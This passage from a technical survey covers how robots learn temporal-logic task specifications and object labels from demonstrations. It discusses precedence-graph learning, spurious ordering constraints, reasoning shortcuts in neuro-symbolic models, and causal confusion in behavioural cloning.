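Suppose the task allows two steps in either order and the teacher picks the order at random each time. The probability that n runs all show the same order is 2 · (1/2)^n, or 2^(1−n). Five free steps form ten pairs, so the expected number of false orders is ten times this probability. (The pairs aren't independent, since A before B and B before C imply A before C, but that doesn't affect the expected number.) The last column of the table gives this probability for a teacher who puts A first 95% of the time, roughly the rate at which people in the table-setting study placed the fork before the spoon.

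| Runs | Free pair always in the same order, random teacher | Expected false orders among ten pairs, random teacher | Free pair always in the same order, 95% habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.625 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 0.00002 | 0.36 |

If the teacher chooses the order at random, ten runs are nearly always enough to show an exception. With the 95% habit, it takes 59 runs to bring the probability of seeing no exception below 5%, although a teacher who deliberately varies the order needs far fewer. If the layout of the room makes everyone start at the sink, no number of runs will show an exception.

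If the teacher has a habit, a likelihood that assumes random choice gives too much weight to such repetition. In the simplest version of the model used by Seminara and colleagues, every step whose preconditions are complete is equally likely to come next. For two steps, a graph that doesn't order them gives the observed sequence a probability of 1/2, while a graph that requires the observed order gives it a probability of 1. Five runs in the same order therefore favour the requirement by 2^5, or 32 to 1, which is the size principle applied to orders.

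### Keeping every order until a run breaks it

Pardowitz and colleagues represent the required orders as a task precedence graph. Its nodes are the steps, and an arrow from A to B means that A must be complete before B can start. After the first demonstration, their program draws an arrow for every pair of steps in the order shown. With each further demonstration, it keeps only the arrows that agree with the new run:

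R_new = R_old ∩ R_run

R_old is the current set of arrows, and R_run contains every order in the new run. Under the counterexample rule, the program keeps an order until a run violates it. In LTL terms, it keeps every precedence clause that all the demonstrations satisfy.

They tested the rule by teaching a system to set a table with a plate, a fork and a cup, which could be placed in any order.

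| Run | Order shown | Orders kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plate, fork, cup | plate before fork, plate before cup, fork before cup |
| 2 | plate, fork, cup | the same three |
| 3 | fork, plate, cup | plate before cup, fork before cup |
| 4 | cup, fork, plate | none |

All three initial orders were false. The second run taught the system nothing about order because it repeated the first.

The rule starts with the strictest graph because a household robot may have to do the task after only one demonstration. If the demonstrations are correct and the program recognises every step correctly, the rule never removes a required order. An owner who finds the robot too rigid can give another demonstration, but may not notice a false order while the robot can still follow it easily.

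Under this rule, one mistake can permanently remove a required order. Dreher and Asfour point out that an apparent exception may come from a demonstrator's slip or from software that misreads the recording. If such errors reverse a particular required pair in 2% of runs, the probability of losing that order within 20 runs is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Collecting more demonstrations therefore removes false orders but also increases the chance of losing true ones.

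Dreher and Asfour instead count how often each order of a pair occurs and drop the pair only when both orders are about equally common. They tested this on simulated runs of taking apart an electric motor, where the housing and the gearbox lid could come off in either order. After ten runs, the method had recognised in over 80% of trials that either part could come off first. If both orders were equally common in the simulation, ten runs would almost certainly include both, so the method's tolerance for errors probably makes it slower to drop false orders.

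### Adding evidence from objects and positions

Knowing what the steps involve can help distinguish a required order from a habitual one. On the third dataset of Seminara and colleagues, the language model Llama 3.1 had an F1 score of 59 out of 100 when given only descriptions of the steps. The best earlier method that learned from sequences scored 55, and their own method scored 72.

Röfer, Stepanova and Valada (2026), in *TaPeR*, also use the way objects move as evidence. Their program builds a task precedence graph from a few demonstrations. Each step is a moment when the demonstrator gains control of an object, for example by picking it up, or releases it. The program also records the objects that could serve as landmarks for the step, such as a plate that someone places a knife beside.

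The program first estimates how consistently A comes before B. If A came first in k of the n runs that contain both steps, the estimate is

T = 1 − I_½(1 + k, 1 + n − k),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. T is the posterior probability that A comes first more than half the time, starting from a uniform prior over how often it does. If A came first in every run, the formula reduces to 1 − 2^−(n+1). Five runs out of five give 1 − 1/64, or 0.984, and four out of five give 0.891.

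A high T shows that one step tends to come first, but this may only be the teacher's habit. If A comes first in 19 of 20 correct runs, T exceeds 0.9999, even though the one exception proves that the order is optional. The counterexample rule would drop the order because of that one run. If the program uses T alone, more demonstrations by the same teacher increase its confidence in an order the task doesn't require.

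The program then checks whether the objects suggest a reason for the order:

- **Shared objects.** T keeps its full value if A picks up an object that B releases, since nobody can put down a cup before picking it up. It also keeps its full value if the object picked up in A is a tool for picking up the object in B, such as tongs for sausages.
- **Relative positions.** If A puts down an object that is a possible landmark for B, the program measures how much the position of B's object relative to that landmark varies between runs. Little variation suggests that the landmark matters, and the program multiplies T by a relevance score between 0 and 1.
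- **No such link.** The program multiplies T by 0.05. Even an order that held in five runs out of five then has a weight of only 0.049.

Next, the program compares the two directions. If C_AB is the weight for A before B and C_BA the weight for the reverse, it replaces C_AB with

C_AB · (2C_AB / (C_AB + C_BA) − 1)².

The result is zero when the two weights are equal. If the object evidence is the same in both directions, an order seen in four of five runs keeps 61% of its weight, and one seen in three of five keeps 10%.

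These weights say that A comes some time before B, perhaps with other steps in between. To find the direct links, the program reduces the weight of A before B when there is a strong indirect path, such as A before C before B. It then prunes the graph:

1. It removes links with a weight below 0.2.
2. It breaks any cycles by cutting weak links. If several cuts would work about equally well, it makes all of them.
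3. Working from the first steps to the last, it removes links into a step that are much weaker than the strongest link into that step.
4. It recalculates the weights and repeats the process until the graph stops changing.
5. It removes a direct link if an indirect path connects the same steps and every link on that path is at least as strong.

Röfer and colleagues tested TaPeR on an existing dataset of 16 short tasks and on eight new tasks with an average of 9.6 steps. They gave the program two to seven demonstrations of each task and compared the links in its graph with the correct ones. For the longer tasks, they made sure that demonstrators varied the order of the steps. On these tasks, TaPeR was the most accurate method with two or three demonstrations, but the counterexample rule was more accurate with more demonstrations.

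The result changed when Röfer and colleagues favoured similar orders in selecting runs from the same recordings. TaPeR then had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the counterexample rule. With seven of these runs, the object evidence raised F1 by 13% over T alone, compared with 3.5% when orders varied. They also tried replacing T with the counterexample rule inside TaPeR. This helped little at best and made the results much worse when the demonstrations lacked variety.

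Another test supports Dreher and Asfour's concern about errors. The experimenters made the program confuse similar events within a run, such as two pickups of the same cup. With a 30% chance of confusion, F1 on the longer tasks fell by 0.20 for the counterexample rule and by 0.07 for TaPeR.

TaPeR replaces the assumption that a constant order is a requirement with an assumption about objects, which can also be wrong. Suppose a cleaner must put out a warning sign before picking up the mop. The two steps share no object, and neither the sign nor the mop is a landmark for the other, so the program would discard this order however often it appeared in the demonstrations. The opposite error is possible at a table where every piece has a fixed place. Because the napkin always lies at the same distance from the glass, the program may treat the glass as a landmark for the napkin and record a habit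 of putting down the glass first as a requirement in the graph.

### What an extra order costs

Shah and colleagues remark that extra ordering constraints do not cause incorrect behaviour. This holds as long as the robot can still satisfy them with reasonable effort, and their formulas contain a safeguard for some of the cases where it cannot. Each precedence clause has the form "if the condition for A holds, then (not B) U A". In their simulated navigation task, the condition is false when a threat covers waypoint A. If the first waypoint is inaccessible, the robot therefore does not have to visit it or satisfy any ordering constraint that begins with it.

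The safeguard works only if the condition detects the problem. In the table-setting study, the conditions recorded which pieces the meal required. Their values stayed fixed throughout each run, so they would not have changed if someone had blocked access to a required piece halfway through.

Dreher and Asfour show how such a blockage can arise in an experiment where the humanoid robot ARMAR-6 had to move cereal bars, soy milk and rusk from a table into a box. The soy milk lay on top of the rusk, so it had to be moved before the rusk. Nine synthetic demonstrations all began with the cereal bars, so the robot's model required the cereal bars to go first. A person then gave one demonstration that began with the soy milk, and the experimenters gave it enough extra weight to remove the false requirement.

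For the test, they hid the cereal bars behind the soy milk. The robot looked for the bars, could not find them, and put away the soy milk instead. This uncovered the bars, and the robot finished the task. The original model would have left the robot stuck, because it wrongly required putting away the bars first, and the robot could not see them until it had moved the soy milk.

An extra ordering constraint can also make an optional step mandatory, because (not B) U A requires A to happen. Suppose a teacher always stops at a tool rack before going to the workbench, although the task requires only the workbench. A robot that learns (not workbench) U rack has no valid plan in a workshop without a rack.

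Even when every step is possible, following an unnecessary order may make the robot drive much farther. Suppose the shelf is 1 metre to the robot's left and the sink is 20 metres to its right. Visiting the shelf first takes 22 metres of driving, and visiting the sink first takes 41. If the battery lasts for 30 metres, requiring the robot to visit the sink first makes the task impossible. This is a particular risk when the order comes from the layout of a room. The teacher went to the sink first because it was close, but in another kitchen it may be far away.

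An extra order can lead directly to incorrect behaviour in planners that choose the least-violating plan when no plan satisfies the whole formula. Suppose the robot must visit the sink and the shelf and stay off wet floors, and it has also learned the false clause (not shelf) U sink. If the only dry route to the sink passes the shelf, the robot must either break the false order or cross the wet floor. Each plan violates one clause, so a planner that weights the clauses equally may cross the wet floor, even though the dry route was correct.

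A monitor that uses the formula to check other people's work makes a different mistake. It reports an error when someone visits the shelf first, even though that order is correct.

Removing a required order can be worse than keeping a false one. Without the rule that the soy milk comes before the rusk, ARMAR-6 might have tried to pull the rusk out from under it. Dreher and Asfour therefore aim to keep all the true constraints and accept some false ones until further demonstrations remove them. This is reasonable if the robot's owner can show it another order, but riskier if the robot works unsupervised in rooms laid out differently from the one where it learned the task.

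## When the propositions themselves are learned from images

So far we have assumed that the labelling function is correct and only the formula can be wrong. A robot with a camera often has to learn the labelling function too, and it can then learn the right formula but the wrong meaning for a proposition in it. Suppose its formula for the kitchen task is F mug and F sink and F shelf, as the teacher intended, but its detector for *mug* responds to red. The robot will then make the same mistakes as one with perfect labels and F red in place of F mug.

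A person who reads the formula F red may notice the mistake, but nobody can find it by reading F mug, because "mug" is only the name a programmer gave to one output of a neural network. Formal verification doesn't find it either, since it takes the detector's output as given.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) describes a self-driving car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The car learns both detectors from data that show only whether stopping was correct. Its *red light* detector may learn to respond to pedestrians too, and the car will still stop at the right times. The mistake becomes dangerous if a new rule lets the car drive on in an emergency when there is no pedestrian on the road. If pedestrians set off only the *red light* detector, the car will not stop for them in an emergency.

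### Learning labels from verdicts

The direct way to train a detector is to have people label many images. To avoid this work, some methods use only one label for each sequence of images, which states whether the whole sequence satisfies a known formula. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, give the example of a factory where packaging must wait until inspection is complete. The network sees pictures of cutting, welding, inspecting and packaging, but nobody tells it which picture shows which activity. Training repeats four steps:

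1. The network gives each image a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for each proposition.
2. The program evaluates the formula on these degrees, for example by treating "and" as multiplication, and gets one number for the whole sequence.
3. It compares this number with the correct verdict, 1 or 0.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

Learning propositions from images requires failed runs as well as successful ones. If every run satisfies F mug, a detector that outputs "mug" for every image fits the data perfectly.

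Even with both kinds of run, a network can judge sequences well while mislabelling most of the images. Andreoni and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Their hardest formulas joined four rules and used eight classes of image. They compared three ways of calculating "and" and "or" from degrees of truth, and averaged the results over ten training runs in each of four settings.

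| Calculation of "and" | Sequences judged correctly, two classes | Images labelled correctly, two classes | Sequences judged correctly, eight classes | Images labelled correctly, eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Minimum (Gödel) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Capped sum (Łukasiewicz) | 96.6% | 94.9% | 87.7% | 37.6% |

With the minimum rule and eight classes, the networks labelled only one image in five correctly, but 86% of their verdicts on sequences were right. Andreoni and colleagues think training got stuck. Under this rule, only one image in each sequence influences the adjustment in step 4, whereas under the product rule they all do. Some of the correct verdicts may have been easy, because a random sequence is likely to break at least one of four rules. These networks still misjudged many sequences, but other wrong labels can give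 the right verdict every time.

### Renamings that keep every verdict

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, define such errors precisely. They assume that exactly one symbol from a set P is true at each moment. A renaming α: P → P replaces each symbol with a symbol from the same set, and may replace several symbols with the same one. It is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one symbol and

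φ(α(x)) = φ(x) for every sequence x in the data.

Here x is the true sequence of symbols, α(x) is the sequence that the faulty labelling function outputs, and φ(x) is the formula's truth value on x. With n symbols there are n^n possible renamings, or 3,125 for five symbols. A shortcut is unremovable if it leaves the truth value unchanged for every possible sequence, so even complete data would not reveal it.

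Let a stand for being at the sink and b for being at the shelf, and consider a labelling function that swaps them.

- **F a and F b.** A run that visits both places still visits both after the swap, and a run that misses one still misses one. No run can expose the swap, so it is unremovable.
- **F (a and F b).** The robot must visit the sink and be at the shelf at that moment or later. Since it can't be at both places at once, the shelf must come later. The run "a, b" satisfies the formula, but after the swap it becomes "b, a", which does not. This one run is enough to rule out the swap.

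The second result depends on a and b being true at different times. If they were only ever true together in the data, the swap would again go unnoticed.

Umili and colleagues counted the renamings that are consistent with complete data for eight formulas over the symbols a, b, c, d and e. The table shows six of these formulas. Each count includes the correct labelling, which leaves every symbol unchanged, and the last column shows how the count arises.

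| Formula | Renamings that keep every verdict | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| F a and F b | 54 | 2 ways to assign a and b × 27 ways to map c, d and e among themselves |
| F a and F b and F c | 24 | 6 ways to assign a, b and c × 4 ways to map d and e |
| F (a and F b) | 27 | a and b fixed × 27 ways to map the rest |
| F (a and F b) and F c | 4 | a, b and c fixed × 4 ways to map d and e |
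| F a and F b and G (not c) | 8 | 2 ways to assign a and b × 4 ways to map d and e |
| F (a and F b) and G (not c) and G (not d) | 4 | a, b and e fixed × 4 ways to map c and d |

An unremovable shortcut cannot harm the task it comes from, because the verdict stays right on every possible run. A robot that confuses the sink with the shelf still visits both. The shortcut can cause harm when someone reuses the same labels for another task. If the owner asks the robot to go only to the sink, it goes to the shelf.

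Finding these shortcuts by brute force is slow, because a program must check for every renaming whether the formula keeps its meaning. Umili and colleagues developed a faster algorithm. It first converts the formula into an automaton, a machine whose states record how far the task has progressed. Then it proceeds as follows:

1. It treats every renaming as a candidate and gives each one all the sequences of length one.
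2. It discards a candidate if the renaming changes the automaton's output on any of these sequences. Longer sequences could not rescue the candidate, because the output must match at every step.
3. It extends the sequences of the remaining candidates by one symbol. It skips extensions that cannot reveal anything new, either because the original and renamed sequences have both reached states that the automaton never leaves, or because the new symbol changes neither state.
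4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to extend.

For the four formulas without an avoidance clause, the algorithm took 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 435 seconds for brute force. For the four with such a clause, it took 0.2 seconds, compared with 400. The algorithm needs only the formula, so a designer can run it before collecting any data to find out which symbols will need direct labels.

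### Symmetric formulas and correlated data

Swapping sink and shelf goes undetected because the formula treats the two places alike, whereas confusing *mug* with *red* goes undetected only because the recordings are too uniform. To describe the second error as a renaming, let the four symbols be *red mug*, *blue mug*, *red bowl* and *empty hand*, and let the task be to hold a mug of either colour at some time. A detector that responds to red reports a blue mug as an empty hand and a red bowl as a red mug.

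Suppose the data contain successful runs with the red mug and failed runs in which the hand stays empty. Of the 256 possible renamings, 64 keep every verdict:

| Runs in the data | Renamings that keep every verdict |
|---|---|
| Red mug (success) and empty hand (failure) | 64 |
| The same, plus a success with only the blue mug | 32 |
| The same, plus a failure with only the red bowl | 16 |

The successful run with the blue mug rules out a detector that responds only to red, but not one that responds to all mugs and everything red, because a detector that accepts too much still fits every success. Only the failed run with the red bowl rules that one out. The 16 remaining renamings may confuse a red mug with a blue one, or a bowl with an empty hand, but they never confuse a mug with something else, so they are all harmless for this task.

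More varied runs can therefore correct errors that come from correlated data, but they cannot remove a symmetry in the formula. Directly labelling some of the images can remove it, and so can adding a second task that uses the same labelling function. For example, F (a and F b) and F c allows four renamings, and so does F (a and F b) and G (not c) and G (not d), but the only renaming they share is the correct labelling. A robot that learns both tasks from complete data must therefore get all five symbols right.

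But a second task doesn't help with the red mug. If every mug in the images is red and nothing else is red, detectors for *mug* and *red* give the same output in every run, and the substitution result applies to every formula.

Marconato and colleagues list four causes of reasoning shortcuts: the structure of the rules, the coverage of the data, the range of functions the network can learn, and the measure of error that training minimises. They note that reducing shortcuts without extensive labelling remains an open problem.

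### Learning labels while acting

Umili and colleagues also used their approach in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent moves around a grid world inspired by Minecraft, with items such as a pickaxe, a door and lava. It has the task formula but no information about which images show which item.

A neural reward machine connects the two. The labelling network gives each image a probability for every symbol, and an automaton built from the formula turns these into probabilities for its own states, which are used to predict the reward. Every 120 episodes, the program adjusts the network to bring the predicted rewards closer to those the agent received.

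A single reward at the end would be weak evidence for learning the labels. If the task is to visit three items in any order, this reward shows only that the last image contained one of the three. Umili and colleagues therefore made the reward grow as the agent got closer to completing the task. In most of their tests, agents that learned the labels this way earned nearly as much reward as agents given the correct ones. But high reward doesn't show that the learned labels are correct. When the items can be visited in any order, a labelling function that swaps the pickaxe and the door predicts the same rewards, because the number of items left to visit is the same either way.

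In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained one labelling network on 10,000 formulas. They gave rewards only when a run had definitely satisfied or violated its formula, and relied on the variety of tasks instead of graded rewards. In a grid world, the network's accuracy levelled off within a million frames, about 5% of training. In a continuous world with coloured zones, its accuracy passed 95%.

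In the continuous world, the agents failed to learn tasks that required them to avoid one zone throughout, even though the labels were over 95% accurate there too. Accurate labels and success at the task therefore don't guarantee each other.

Pannacci and colleagues also placed the items at random in every episode. They explain that with a fixed layout, the network would only have to recognise one image for each symbol. It might then identify the door by its position in the room and fail if the door moved. Random placement removes the correlation between an item and its position. But both research groups assume that only one symbol is true at a time, so their tests could not include separate propositions for "mug" and "red" that are true of the same object.

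### Learning propositions as regions of space

Some propositions describe where the robot is, and a learner can represent them as regions with unknown boundaries. In *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson extend their 2020 method to learn the formula and these regions together. In their experiments the regions are boxes, and the method learns the positions of their sides. A detour in a demonstration is evidence of a constraint, as it is when learning the order of steps.

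Suppose a robot has to visit a rectangular area on its way from (0, 0) to (10, 0), with distances in metres. It drives straight to (5, 3) and then straight to the goal. The bottom edge of the area must lie at y = 3, because if it were any lower, the robot could have taken a shorter path. The path does not determine where the other three edges are, so the area could be 1 metre deep or 20.

In a second run, the robot drives from (0, 1) to (0, 11) and turns at (2, 6). This fixes the area's left edge at x = 2. Every rectangle that fits both runs contains the points with x between 2 and 5 and y between 3 and 6. Points with x below 2 or y below 3 are outside the area. The demonstrations don't determine whether any other point is inside it.

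Chou and colleagues calculate such sets by checking whether any region that fits the demonstrations would exclude a given point. If none would, the point is guaranteed to be inside. A planner that has to reach the region can aim for these points and avoid relying on the uncertain ones. The guarantee has three conditions:

- The learner already has the correct formula structure and cost function.
- No small change would make a demonstration cheaper without breaking a constraint.
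- The true region has the shape that the learner assumes.

A spurious correlation can violate the third condition. If the teacher always went to the mug, and the mug was always on the same table, the method will find a region around the table. The teacher's actual goal moves with the mug, so no fixed region can represent it, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

When the formula's structure is also unknown, Chou and colleagues instead prove that their algorithm returns a shortest formula that makes every demonstration a lowest-cost way to do the task, provided the language it searches contains one. The proof requires a planner that always finds a lower-cost run if one exists, which the faster planner used in their experiments does not guarantee. Several formulas can meet these conditions, so the returned formula may still differ from the teacher's.

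The assumption about cost does help the learner ignore incidental facts. In a simulated drink-serving task, both demonstrations passed through a region irrelevant to the task. A method that keeps everything the demonstrations share would have included the region in its formula, but the algorithm left it out because passing through it had not raised the cost of the paths and a shorter formula was enough to explain them.

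The names of the regions can still be wrong. In another simulation, a quadrotor had to visit three regions, p1, p2 and p3, and avoid a building, p4. The learner had no labels, only the information that p4 touches the ground. After one flight, it returned a formula that required visiting p2, p3 and p4 and avoiding p1. It had swapped the names of a target and the building, because one flight did not show which region reached the ground. With two or more flights, it recovered the correct formula.

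As in the visiting tasks of Umili and colleagues, the names of the three targets remained interchangeable because the formula treats the targets alike. Labels from another source would determine which name belongs to which target. For a proposition such as "the robot holds the cup", a sensor in the gripper could provide the labels.

### Labels from separately trained detectors

Another option is to train the detectors on labelled images before using them in a formula. Chou and colleagues did this when they transferred a formula from virtual reality to a real robot arm. A network trained on pictures of household objects located the items on the table. It wrongly estimated that a mustard bottle was upside down and that a pitcher was turned by about 90 degrees, but its estimates were good enough for the delivery task.

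*FVScore* (2026) uses separate tools to check temporal formulas against videos. Depending on the proposition, a tool examines a single frame, a segment of the video or a time-stamped sound. A tool can also compare a sound with what is visible at that moment.

Training on labelled images prevents the names from being swapped, because each picture of a mug is labelled as one. But a detector can still confuse mugs with the colour red if nearly all the mugs in the pictures are red. Using a separate detector for each proposition doesn't prevent this, since the mug detector can still respond to red. An ordinary accuracy test may also miss the problem. If 95% of the mugs in the test images are red, a detector that responds only to red will find 95% of the mugs. Reporting results separately for blue mugs and red bowls would expose the error.

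## Causal confusion in imitation learning and how far the comparison holds

A mug detector that responds to red relies on something that happened to accompany the right answer in training. Similarly, robots that imitate actions directly, without a formula, can rely on something that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them. Researchers call this causal confusion and have tested it far more thoroughly than spurious clauses, but only some of their findings apply to formulas.

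Most of these experiments use behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's next action from what the expert could observe. The trained network is a policy, a function from observations to actions, which the robot applies at every moment without a planner.

### The brake light

The idea comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two networks that learn to drive from recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking, the light predicts the next action well. Both networks fit the recordings, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, which means when it is already braking.

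Their causal graph shows why the light is misleading. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the features of the current observation, A the expert's current action, and Z the previous observation and action together. Arrows run from Z to every feature, but only some features, such as a pedestrian on the road, have an arrow to A. The brake light has no arrow to A, but it still correlates with A because the light and the pedestrian both depend on Z. In the recordings, the expert chose the previous action, so the light usually came on for a good reason. Once the network drives, it chooses the previous action itself, and the light no longer indicates that braking is right.

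Observing a value is different from setting it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a lawn sprinkler. Days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes tend to fall at a particular time of year, so they differ from other days in other ways too. Switching it on for ten minutes by hand does not change the season. Likewise, an expert is probably braking if the brake light is on, but wiring the light to stay on would not make the expert brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can predict the expert's actions under all such interventions only if it has the right causal graph.

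### Better predictions, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. The action appeared as an extra number in the control tasks and as a symbol drawn on the screen in the games. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the added action.

All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

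They also reproduce results from a driving simulator, where Wang and colleagues had trained networks with and without the car's recent path as an input.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot (the reported spreads are 5.72 and 2.55), but the other two driving measures agree with them. Ordinary overfitting would have made the predictions on held-out recordings worse, but they were better. However, the comparison does not establish which part of the history caused the network's errors.

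### Why statistical tests did not find the cause

Some algorithms try to recover a causal graph from recorded data alone. In this graph, a feature should be a cause of the action only if it gives information about the action that Z does not. De Haan and colleagues measured this for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. The inputs were the two numbers that make up the car's state and the previous action.

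| Input | Information about the action (bits) | Information beyond Z (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First state variable (a cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second state variable (a cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

All three inputs correlate with the action, but none adds much once Z is known, so none would pass the test as a cause. This is because the car's movement is deterministic. Its previous state and action fix its present state exactly, so the present state can add nothing to Z. The previous action is part of Z, so its true value in the last column is zero. The 0.027 must be estimation error, and the values for the two real causes are even lower than that.

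### Training a policy for every set of features

De Haan and colleagues could not tell from the recordings which features caused the expert's actions, so they trained a policy for every possible set of causes. Each of the n features may or may not be a cause, which gives 2ⁿ sets. MountainCar has 8 sets, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 14 inputs, has 16,384.

One network represents all these policies. At each training step, the program draws a random list G of n zeros and ones, multiplies the features by it so that the excluded ones become zero, and gives the network both the result and G. Afterwards, choosing a particular G gives the policy that uses only those features. There are two ways to find the best one:

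- **Expert queries.** The program runs a mixture of the policies, picks out the situations in which they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It favours the subsets whose policies match the answers.
- **Trial runs.** The program lets a policy perform the task, records the total reward, and favours subsets that earn more.

Testing every subset would take too long, so the program uses linear regression to estimate one weight for each feature. This assumes that a subset's score is roughly the sum of its features' contributions.

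Both methods identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper. The method that uses trial runs needed tens of them to bring the reward close to that of a policy without the misleading input. GAIL, which adjusts a policy until its runs resemble the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert about situations the learner gets into, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

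In the Atari games, trial runs worked well but expert queries did not. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring points. Their method also requires each input to represent a single fact. When they used a rotation to mix MountainCar's three inputs, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

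### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, study the most common form of causal confusion, in which a policy repeats its previous action. In their example, a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always copies the last action predicts the driver's actions correctly except at the moment the driver sets off, but when that policy controls the car, it never moves from the light.

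They expect this copycat problem when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the previous action can be inferred from the policy's input. To test for it, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. The cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six simulated robots. On Hopper, the prediction error for the cloned policy was one-eighth of that for the expert.

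Their remedy removes information about the previous action from the policy's internal representation. A second network learns to predict the previous action from that representation, and the policy learns to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct current action, so training does not push the policy to discard information the two actions share. Together with a penalty on the total amount of information, this raised the reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780.

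On Hopper, the remedy without that penalty increased the error in predicting held-out expert actions more than tenfold, yet raised the reward from 293 to 683. Choosing the policy with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lower reward. History was still useful in five of the six environments, where policies that saw two frames outperformed those that saw only one, because a single frame did not show how fast the robot was moving.

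### The objection that the problem is not causal

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the problem is covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and in use. The policy's own mistakes cause this difference. If the car brakes once by mistake, the brake light comes on, so the car brakes again and gets into situations that the expert's demonstrations don't cover.

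They point out that nothing in de Haan's experiments is hidden from the learner. A network that sees every feature and has enough data on every combination of features will learn what the expert does for each combination. If the recordings included many moments when the brake light was on and the road was clear, the network would learn to release the brake. On this view, the policy fails because such moments are too rare or because the network cannot represent the expert's rule.

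The feedback can make small errors compound. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations from the recordings. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as fast as T²ε instead of Tε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100, so in the worst case every step could be wrong.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. If the learner can represent the expert's policy, more data is enough. If it can't, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, training can use a simulator to find the situations the learner reaches and give more weight to demonstrations of them. If the expert never visits some of those situations, the learner has to query the expert about what to do in them.

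As evidence, Spencer and colleagues show that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations performs nearly as well as the expert on most of seven common benchmarks. These scores are only indirect evidence about tasks where the previous action is added to the input. But they say they also repeated experiments in which others had reported poor results from cloning, including de Haan's, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. They accept that even unlimited data would not help if a hidden variable influenced both the features and the action.

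The two sides agree that the recordings lack moments when the brake light is on but there is no need to brake, or the reverse. They disagree mainly about what to call the problem and how to make up for the missing moments.

### How recent work describes the problem

The terminology is still unsettled. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) treats causal confusion as a correlation among observed variables, with no hidden causes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard in the brake-light example as a hidden cause of both the light and the braking. Either description can be right, depending on whether the camera captures the hazard.

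The copycat problem also depends on the kind of policy. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared older policies that output a single best action with diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. The older policies' actions were more predictable from past actions than the expert's, as Wen and colleagues had found, but the diffusion policies' actions were much less predictable than the expert's. Torne, Tang and colleagues therefore took the opposite approach to Wen's and trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions, which on average tripled the success rate of policies that take a long history as input.

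Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute the failures to poor coverage, since demonstrations contain only a tiny share of the possible histories. In one simulated task, a robot entering a seven-digit password had to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers also trained the robot's network to report this count. Its reports became more accurate on new expert runs, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The extra training did not help, even though the task required the count, because the network could infer it from cues found only in expert runs.

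Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), however, trained nearly 200 diffusion policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that long histories often did no harm, given a suitable network and enough data. When these policies failed, they usually had trouble handling the object rather than remembering what to do with it. Agarwal and colleagues add that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion explains failures of diffusion policies.

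The failure can still be severe. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, keep a large robot policy fixed and train a small network to correct it, on data from moments when a person takes over. The network's target is the person's action minus the large policy's action. If the small network also receives the large policy's action as input, it can cancel that action by copying it with the sign reversed. It must then learn the person's entire behaviour from a few examples, instead of just a correction.

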